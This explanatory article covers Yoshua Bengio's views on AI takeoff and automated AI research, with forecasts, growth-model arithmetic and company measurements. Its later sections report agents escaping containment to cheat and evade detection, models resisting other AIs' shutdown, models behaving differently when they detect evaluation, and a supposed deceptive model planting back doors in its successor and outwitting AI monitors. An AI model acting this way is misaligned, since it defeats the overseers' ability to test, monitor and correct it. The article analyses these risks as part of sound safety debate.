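# Yoshua Bengio on AI takeoff and the automation of AI research

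## Who Bengio is and how his view of the pace of AI changed

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who helped to create deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data and underlies today's AI systems. He took up neural networks as a graduate student in the 1980s, received his doctorate from McGill University in 1991 and joined the Université de Montréal in 1993. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. He founded Mila, Quebec's AI institute, and more recently LawZero, an AI safety organisation. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, England. Since 2023 he has warned publicly that people could lose control of advanced AI, and that AI systems able to do AI research could compress years of progress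 into months and leave too little time for safety measures.

### Takeoff, intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement

Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less. The usual proposed mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. If this loop speeds up enough, the result is an intelligence explosion, which Bengio and 21 co-authors define as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). The loop does not guarantee an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so that progress slows even as AI systems keep improving their successors.

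*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In an argument published in 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In this form, the argument doesn't specify how fast machines would improve or account for anything besides intelligence that designing them may require. Many AI researchers still reject the idea.

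Bengio works through the argument about takeoff in his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, where he writes of moving "possibly in a matter of months from AGI to ASI". He does not use the word "takeoff" there, and it is more the field's term than his. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean an AI at least as good as a human expert at basically any cognitive task, excluding physical work. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is more capable than that.

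### From decades to years

Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Bengio thought superhuman AI was a distant prospect. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he recalled that he had read books about AI safety but hadn't taken the subject seriously until he saw from ChatGPT that the field was moving much faster than he and his colleagues had anticipated. He then began to think about the future of his children and grandchild. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, posted in June 2023, an imagined sceptic calls it a waste of time to guard against machines nobody can yet describe, and asks whether anyone could have worked out airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers. Bengio begins his reply by admitting that he used to think exactly the same.

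The source of the progress unsettled him. He told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that the method behind the new chatbots was not revolutionary, but that developers had combined it with far more data and computing power. The size of the resulting jump surprised him. He reasoned in the FAQ that if scale had brought language models that far, minor changes to the algorithms might close the remaining gap. He thought deep learning had largely captured intuition but still lacked deliberate reasoning, and he believed researchers could be close to a breakthrough on that.

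He gave estimates in both texts and again in December 2023, in the *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) for a Senate forum on AI risk. He was not always estimating the date of the same development.

| Date and text | What the estimate is about | Estimate | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT, as he recalled it in 2023 | Superhuman AI; human-level AI | 20 to 100 years; a few decades to a century | He abandoned both in 2023 |
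| June 2023, *FAQ* | Superhuman AI, which outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks | 5 to 20 years, with 95% confidence | The window runs from mid-2028 to mid-2043 |
| July 2023, *Written Testimony* | Human-level AI, comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks | A few years to a couple of decades | Open |
| December 2023, *Written Statement* | AGI, meaning generalist and autonomous systems that match or surpass humans in most or all knowledge work | A few years to a few decades | Open |
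| July 2024, *Reasoning through arguments* | The passage from AGI to ASI | Possibly months | Untested |

Almost any outcome would fit the phrases "a few years" and "a few decades". Only the June 2023 interval has a probability attached, and it would be proved wrong if superhuman AI arrived before mid-2028, in which case Bengio, often cast as an alarmist, would have expected it too late. The evidence since then favours the early end of his ranges. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems of 2026 complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks that take seconds in 2023. The same systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work, and they fail at some debugging that experienced researchers can do. Completing research tasks of a few days is also a narrower achievement than reaching human level across most cognitive work.

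By July 2024 he was declining to give a number. Progress could continue at the same rate, he wrote, or it could stall and AGI could take decades. He was surprised a second time five months later, when OpenAI published early test results for o3, a reasoning model, which spends extra computation working through a problem before it answers. The text of the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) was finished on 5 December 2024, before the results came out, so Bengio added a note as Chair. He wrote that on a key test of abstract reasoning, o3 had achieved a breakthrough that many experts, "including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". He took the results as evidence that the pace of progress might stay high or even increase, but pointed out that nobody outside the company yet knew how o3 performed on open-ended, real-world work. He had been right to list reasoning as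 a missing piece eighteen months before, and right to suspect that the gap might close quickly, but the result on that test still came sooner than he expected.

In a joint 2026 forecast, Chan, Bengio and their colleagues expect AI systems to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They cite tentative extrapolations under which AI would handle months-long research projects by mid-2028. The forecast covers only the automation of AI research and does not give a date for superintelligence, either from the group or from Bengio personally.

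### How AI research by AI entered his writing

Bengio's first long essay on the danger of AI, *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (May 2023), argues that AI systems can gain skill rapidly even with humans still doing the AI research. An AI system can copy itself onto many computers, and the copies can pool what each learns, so the group gains skill faster than any person could.

A month later the idea appeared in a single clause of the *FAQ*. Bengio wrote that AI differs from other dangerous technologies because nobody has ever built a technology smarter than humans "which could itself create even smarter versions of itself". He said he worried most about a different scenario, in which someone finds an algorithmic improvement, applies it with the huge computing resources that already exist, and suddenly has a system far more capable than any other. In his Senate testimony of July 2023 he again mentioned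 the idea only in passing, when he listed algorithms among the sources of an AI's power and described them as designed by researchers "or invented by the AI itself".

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote in 2023 and *Science* published in May 2024, has one sentence on the subject. They wrote that progress in AI enables faster AI progress because AI assistants increasingly automate programming, data collection and chip design. This is a modest feedback effect, with people still in charge of the research. In his December 2023 statement to the Senate forum, Bengio described a more dangerous case, in which a system that already pursues undesirable goals might engineer more advanced AI to achieve them better. He listed this as one of several strategies such a system might use, so the self-improvement would come after people had begun to lose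 control.

*Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* presents the automation of AI research as a reason events could move too fast. Bengio is answering people who accept that AGI may come but doubt that anything far beyond it will. He replies that the danger arises if AI matches the best people at AI research, even if it doesn't match every other human ability. Training such a system is expensive, but running many copies is comparatively easy, just as one trained GPT-4 could serve millions of users at once. Copies of a single trained model could therefore do the work of hundreds of thousands of researchers without tiring, possibly all inside one corporation. They would probably speed up progress "by leaps and bounds", and could then build more capable AI, which would speed up progress again.

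The passage is a few sentences long and contains no model. Bengio assumes that more researchers mean much faster progress, and he does not discuss how much a shortage of chips for experiments or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas might slow the copies down. He hedges accordingly, calling the acceleration "likely" and a timescale of months only possible.

### What the International AI Safety Report adds

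Both editions of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, carry a disclaimer against taking its findings for his opinions. He has ultimate responsibility for the text, but it synthesises research by many people. The first edition had 96 contributing experts and the second had over 100, and neither recommends specific policies. The experts are also more guarded than he is about automated research.

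The 2025 edition describes the effect of AI on the pace of AI research as "understudied". It lists uses of AI that were already common in this research, such as writing code, selecting training data and replacing human feedback. It also describes an experiment that compared AI agents with expert engineers on open-ended AI research tasks. The agents did better when given two hours or less, while the humans did better when given eight hours or more. Bengio himself wrote in the Chair's note that o3 made it more pressing to understand how developers' use of AI affects the speed of further development.

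A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, quantified the disagreement. A pilot study asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% when they assumed that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. So even people who assumed something close to Bengio's premise mostly did not expect his conclusion, at least in the form of a threefold speed-up sustained over two years. The report also uses four scenarios for AI in 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They range from stalled progress to dramatic acceleration, and the report presents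 all four as plausible.

The 2026 edition, published in February, projected from past trends that AI would complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030. By September, Chan and colleagues were describing systems that already did AI research tasks lasting hours to days. The comparison is inexact because the earlier projection required success in 80% of attempts, but it suggests that the projection was too cautious. It does not settle whether automating AI research speeds up AI progress, a question on which the 2026 edition found minimal empirical evidence.

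### Uncertainty and unacceptable stakes

Bengio does not claim that catastrophe is certain, or even that superhuman AI is near. It could still be decades away, he wrote in the *FAQ*, adding that he hoped so. His case rests on the combination of large uncertainty with stakes he considers unacceptable, and he set out its structure as a poll that readers could take themselves. It asks for the probability of four statements, on the assumption that society and regulation do not change in relevant ways:

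- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct one in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- D: if A happens, and then B or C, existing defences will be enough to prevent catastrophe.

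The approximate risk is then

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, treating them as independent. Suppose, for illustration, that A and D are each 50% likely and B and C are each 10% likely. The risk is then just under 5%. If D rises to 90%, the risk falls below 1%. So someone who shares Bengio's view of how fast AI will advance can still worry much less if they trust existing defences more.

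Critics have compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny probability is decisive because the possible loss is infinite. Bengio replied in the July 2024 essay that the probabilities here are not tiny, citing a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause harm on the level of human extinction. He added that his argument does not need infinite losses, since many outcomes short of extinction would be bad enough. He trusts the 5% figure only "to some extent", much as one might trust economists' long-range predictions, and says that such numbers cannot drive policy alone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes his Scientist AI design, repeats the point that an unlikely but very severe event can be just as worrying as a likely one.

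He concludes from this that people who say there is nothing to worry about should provide very strong evidence. He also argues that waiting for certainty could mean starting too late, because laws, regulators and treaties take years, sometimes decades, to put in place, and nobody knows when AGI will arrive. He accepts that caution has downsides, but says that finding a cure for cancer a bit later may be worth it.

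The argument alone cannot determine how much sacrifice is justified. The 2025 report describes, but does not resolve, an "evidence dilemma" in which measures taken early, on thin evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed. Bengio favors acting early, in large part because of the speed of progress. He wrote in 2023 that if the intelligence of AI systems grows slowly enough, people and institutions have a chance to adapt and reduce the risks as they appear, but that the danger of mishaps increases greatly if it grows too quickly.

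## How automated research could speed up AI progress

In 2024, Bengio wrote that copies of one trained model could do the work of hundreds of thousands of researchers, but he gave no calculation. Chan and colleagues gave one in their September 2026 paper. Bengio is the seventh of its 22 authors, so he endorsed the paper, but the wording is the group's. Hinton also signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The companies may benefit if people think automated research is close, though their staff also see evidence that outsiders don't. Chan and colleagues call an intelligence explosion far from certain, as Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*.

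### From better AI to a larger workforce

In the proposed loop, AI systems that get better and faster at research enlarge the effective workforce, meaning the number of human researchers it would take to do the same work. That workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

The improvements could come from hardware or software. Software here includes data, algorithms, code and working methods. A better chip design requires years of manufacturing and construction before it speeds up research, but a developer can put an improved model to work on its successor almost immediately. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on an explosion driven by software alone, with the stock of chips roughly constant.

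Chip design has long had a feedback loop, since engineers use each generation of chips to run the tools for designing the next. But people did much of the work, so better tools sped up only part of it. As AI takes over more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the work that leads to the next one.

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the workforce with a single division. OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, a token being the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the authors treat as one researcher's working day. So:

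10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

The estimate is 20 million researchers, with a tenfold margin of error either way, or 2 million to 200 million. Frontier developers now employ thousands of researchers.

No company has such a workforce yet. The estimate assumes that AI systems can match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI devotes every token it can generate to research. Using a tenth of those tokens would still give 200,000 researchers at the low end of the range, about the scale Bengio suggested in 2024. It is unclear how much they would speed up progress, since they would duplicate one another's work and share the same chips for experiments.

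### The condition for acceleration

To connect the workforce to the pace of progress, Chan and colleagues borrow an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software, and t is time, so dA/dt is the speed at which software improves.
- E is effective research labour, human or automated.
- λ (lambda) measures the returns to adding labour. Doubling E multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^λ.
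- β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as software improves.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of software quality, A^(−β) × E^λ. Now suppose that AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. The growth rate becomes

c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ.

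Better software therefore raises the growth rate by supplying more researchers and lowers it by using up the easier ideas. The growth rate rises overall if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1, stays constant if they equal 1, and falls if they are below 1.

The step from A to E is less certain when software improves by making models more capable instead of cheaper to run. In that case, Chan and colleagues still assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A, but they call this assumption potentially questionable.

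They take their values for λ and β from a 2025 study by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. Recent estimates put the current doubling time, from software improvements alone, at about 4.5 months. The second doubling would take 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. Together, nine doublings take

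4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At a constant pace, they would take 40.5 months. By the end of the 17 months, the growth rate has risen more than tenfold, so progress that would have taken a year at the original pace takes about five weeks.

A smaller λ reverses the result. If it were 0.8, with β unchanged, each doubling would take about 16% longer than the one before.

| | λ = 1.40 | λ = 1.01 | λ = 0.8 |
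|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, r | 1.39 | 1 | 0.79 |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 14 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 40.5 months | 78 months |

### How secure the numbers are

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but their 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1. If r is below 1, full automation could still bring a burst of progress, but it would fade.

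Growth in computing power may also have pushed these estimates too high. During steady progress, r in the equation equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research labour. But developers' computing power was also growing fast over the years in the data, and some of the gains attributed to researchers may have depended on it. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives large gains when developers train with a lot of compute and fairly small gains when they don't. In a software-driven explosion the stock of chips would hardly grow, so r would be lower than the historical data suggest. If compute accounted for about 28% of the measured growth in software quality, an average r of 1.39 would fall to 1. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the bias but do not estimate its size.

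Other errors could run the opposite way. Most estimates leave out gains from better tools and from post-training, the further training a model gets after its main training run. A more capable model may also be worth more than a larger number of weaker ones, since even a huge team of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the authors who had published in each subfield, a crude measure that could err in either direction.

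The value of λ also looks high. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) explains that λ is at most 1 in the growth theory behind the equation, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. Lowering λ to 1 while leaving r unchanged has a limited effect, with the tenfold acceleration taking about 23 months instead of 17.

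Ord's main concern is the generation time, which is how long it takes to go once around the loop. Taken literally, the equation implies infinitely many doublings within about 19 months, which Chan and colleagues agree is impossible. Ord shows that growth of this kind requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. Large training runs can now take three months or more, but in the worked example every doubling from the third onward takes less time than that. Developers can avoid part of this delay by repeatedly improving the same model in post-training, or by training more efficiently, but Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence of how much time this could save. The later part of the 17 months is therefore much less certain than the early part.

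Ord also points out that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with no increase in intelligence. He thinks this model may be a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### Chips, data and tasks that resist automation

The equation leaves out limits on compute and data. Researchers test ideas by training models, so a larger workforce needs chips for its experiments. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence available suggests that a software-driven explosion is impossible. Better algorithms alone would not remove this limit, because they make experiments and large runs more efficient by the same proportion. It is unclear whether experiments must grow this way. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and automated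 researchers might learn to do this better, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier.

Data is a tighter limit in some fields than in others. Internet data is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers now train models on the models' own attempts at problems, which a computer can check. This method suits AI research, because an AI system can change software, run it and measure the result. It suits biology less, because laboratory feedback is slow and expensive. Fast progress in AI research might therefore produce AI systems that are superhuman at programming long before any are superhuman at biology.

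A few tasks that AI can't do could hold up all the others. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, and nothing else could proceed without it, the whole process could run at most ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough overcomes such bottlenecks, but they have no data on which tasks will be left for people.

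Choosing what to investigate may be harder to automate than engineering. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, questions from unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work. The agents could do the engineering, but they were bad at choosing hypotheses and deciding what evidence would answer the question, and they continued with approaches that had clearly failed. Salvaggio argues that developers have made models much better at work a computer can grade, but that this improvement may not carry over to research judgement. This is a serious objection to forecasts based on coding scores. However, Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems sometimes predicted better than human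 experts which research ideas would succeed.

Many researchers had made the same distinction before these results existed. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI would produce ideas easily enough but struggle to tell good ones from bad. In sixteen interviews, researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Compute came up as a possible limit in eleven interviews, and data in five.

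Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Sceptics pointed out that companies have an incentive to exaggerate for investors. A former researcher at a frontier company said that people inside the labs had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Despite doubts about an explosion, 20 of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. The sample was small and not random, since 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part. The interviews also took place before most of the automation that companies reported in 2026.

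### What companies have measured

Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. Neither figure measures how much faster the company makes progress. A team can automate a quarter of its tasks and gain little if the remaining tasks limit how fast it can work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

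Employees' estimates of their productivity gains are also weak evidence. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* expressed strong doubt about a reported fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, one of Anthropic's models. A month later METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, partly because the sample was too small and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

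OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how unevenly coding agents perform across research work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). These failures matter to the loop because more efficient inference would let the same chips run more automated researchers.

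The best evidence on overall speed comes from Anthropic, though the company withheld much of it. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it believed the research was not yet twice as fast. It said it had become less confident of that estimate because its tests no longer registered further improvement. METR then spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the measurement behind this estimate: scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast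 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, along with METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

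The public evidence is less clear. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's released models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, and that the case for a lasting acceleration depends on models the company has kept internal. Reasoning models could also explain faster progress, even if AI did none of the research. Epoch AI, a research group, found that they improve about two to three times as fast as other models. But they were already in use for much of METR's baseline period, so they probably explain only part of the difference.

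Even if the doubling is real, it falls short of the threefold speed-up over two years that forecasters considered for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and far short of the tenfold acceleration in the worked example. But a doubling of overall progress may require a much larger increase in research labour, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

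AI progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that labour must increase ten times. Anthropic employees informally report a figure of about twelve times. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

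The same arithmetic gives a reason to doubt that the loop would accelerate. If labour and compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes for simplicity, ten times the labour with the same chips makes the search for better algorithms only about 3.2 times as fast. With Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40, which is based on counts of published authors, it would be 25 times as fast. Cotra's assumption amounts to a λ of 0.5, so the loop would accelerate only if β were below 0.5, half the value Chan and colleagues use. They write that researchers can't estimate r properly without knowing how companies divide their spending among human staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and that much of this information exists only inside the companies.

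## Why he opposes letting untrusted AI design its successors

Bengio's main objection to automated AI research is that companies could end up relying on powerful AI systems designed by earlier, deceptive ones. This could happen even if progress never accelerated. Acceleration would make it worse, because people would have less time to find a problem in one generation before it shaped the next.

### What the companies are aiming for

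In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that the growing automation of its research points to a system that, with enough compute, can design and develop its own successor without people. The company gives no date for this. It says it has not reached that point and may never do so, but that it could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in June, in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, that Anthropic wants AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case this happens.

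### What Bengio asks of them

In an interview recorded in April 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin asked Bengio whether AI companies had any common practice so crazy that they should stop it. Bengio asked them not to let an untrusted AI system design the next generation of AI systems. He called doing so "the most crazy, dangerous bet" and said the companies were on track to make it. An untrusted system is one whose honesty and goals its developer cannot verify, and Bengio applies the term to today's AI agents in general.

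He would accept automated research by an AI system if its developer had very strong evidence that it was not deceptive. He did not say how much an AI system can help build its successor before it counts as designing it, which matters because AI already writes most of Anthropic's code. A strict reading of his request would require Anthropic to reverse much of how it works, while a looser one would apply only when AI systems decide what to build, which they still do much less well than people.

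The joint paper of September 2026 is more cautious. In it, Bengio and his co-authors urge governments to act, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*, and ask them to prepare ways to pace or pause automated research. Bengio himself goes further. He wants companies to hold back now, without waiting for a law or for signs of an intelligence explosion. Some of his co-authors work for companies that are pursuing the practice he wants to stop.

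### How a deceptive model could shape its successor

Bengio's September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traces unwanted goals to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate text by people who were pursuing their own goals, and it picks up some of those goals. In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, developers adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Part of this training rewards whatever human raters are likely to approve of, and a model can win approval by flattering the raters or hiding things from them.

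The resulting system behaves as if it were pursuing goals that nobody wrote down. Some of these, such as staying in operation and gaining control over its surroundings, are useful for almost any other goal, and researchers call them instrumental goals. Bengio says that words like "seek" and "try" are shorthand for this behaviour, and that his argument doesn't require AI systems to be conscious.

His evidence includes the 2026 incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), which *TIME* published two days before the essay, he called recent cybersecurity incidents a "real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control". The essay describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. This is good evidence that agents can act against their developers' intentions,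 but weaker evidence that they have lasting hidden goals, since an agent can cheat on a task without having any aim beyond it.

In the interview, Bengio also cited experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He found this hard to explain as a product of reward, because protecting another AI brings no obvious benefit. He suspected that models had learned it from human writing. If he is right, changing the reinforcement learning alone would not fix the problem.

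Better tests might not catch such a model before it did any research, because the most advanced models can often tell when someone is testing them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Bengio says that they then behave differently in order to pass, "presumably" because of a drive for self-preservation. The developer therefore can't easily tell whether a model that passes every test of honesty is honest or pretending.

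Pretending becomes more dangerous when the model does AI research. Bengio worries that it could put a back door, a hidden way around security controls, into the code for a more powerful system, and so help future versions of itself escape human control. He expects AI systems to produce code and algorithms too complicated for people to understand or read in full. The back door is the most speculative part of his argument, and he gave no example of a model planting one in its successor.

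People could lose control of AI even without a deliberate plot by the AI. Anthropic, which is automating its research, acknowledges much of the danger that Bengio describes. It writes that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors, growing more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. It adds that developers might fail to build the tools they would need to detect this.

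People are also likely to see less of the work. At Anthropic, AI now writes code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated reviewer, also a Claude model, checks every proposed change. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. This is useful, but the reviewer would have missed the rest, and a flaw that a capable model had hidden on purpose would probably be harder to find than an ordinary bug.

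Bengio doubts that AI monitors would be enough. A small, specialised monitor may miss the tricks of a more capable agent. A large monitor could be capable enough, but developers train it the same way as the agent, so they have no more reason to trust it than the agent. He compares such a monitor to a prison guard whom the prisoners might corrupt. Wiblin pointed out that Anthropic had used its Mythos model to monitor Mythos itself, and predicted that companies would one day justify fully automated research by saying that the AI had monitored itself and found nothing wrong.

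Bengio admits that nobody can guarantee that the companies' current safety methods will fail. Wiblin thought the methods were more likely than not to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. Bengio considers even a 1% chance of disaster unacceptable, so both can believe the methods will probably work and still agree that companies shouldn't rely on them.

### Why companies continue

Bengio explains the companies' behaviour as a prisoner's dilemma. A company that races takes the lead if its rival slows down and avoids falling behind if its rival races too, so both race even if they would prefer that neither did. He said that a company that put safety first would not deploy a dangerous model, and would then drop out of the competition and become irrelevant.

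Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that many company leaders share his concerns, but that OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do anything positive with AI. He also thinks that people who want to feel good about their work become too optimistic about it. He includes himself, and says this is why he paid little attention to the risks before ChatGPT. In an October 2026 letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he told researchers in the industry that he had fallen into motivated reasoning, believing what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved.

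If safety-minded staff follow the letter's advice and leave, fewer people inside the companies will be looking for the hidden flaws that worry Bengio. Their departure could still help if it slowed the companies down or brought more talent to safer designs.

In Bengio's account of the competition, a company that holds back becomes irrelevant, so a company that does as he asks may just lose its place to one that doesn't. Anthropic itself argues that a pause by one company would change who leads but achieve much less than a coordinated pause, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

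However, Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a company would keep racing even if it knew its rivals had stopped. If Anthropic means what it says and its rivals feel the same way, the main obstacle is that none of them can check what the others are doing. But in November 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accused the company of helping to create the danger.

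### Can automated research make AI safer?

Companies reply more directly that AI systems can also do safety research, in addition to research that makes AI more capable. Anthropic's best example is an experiment from April 2026, in which its agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People would face a similar problem in supervising AI more capable than themselves.

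The experiment measured how much a method could close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

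The result shows that AI can do useful safety research when someone gives it a clear target. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The experiment also had correct answers to score against, whereas none exist for whether a new model is secretly deceptive, and a deceptive model would have a reason to get that question wrong. Automated safety research is therefore easiest to trust when people can check the results themselves, which is hardest to do for deception, where Bengio most wants reassurance.

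Anthropic also points out that people still set the direction of research. If AI systems begin to build their successors, the company expects most human effort to move to oversight and verification. Bengio would presumably welcome that effort, but it answers his objection only if people can understand what they are checking. Anthropic says that how the alignment problem will be solved, if it is, is among the things it is least certain about. Models might find solutions that people have missed, wisely decide to stop, or pass on flaws that get worse.

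### What would make an AI system trustworthy enough

Bengio's alternative is Scientist AI, which LawZero is developing. Its core is a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Today's language models learn to produce what a person might say or would like to hear. The predictor would learn from mostly the same text, but with two changes that should keep it from acquiring goals.

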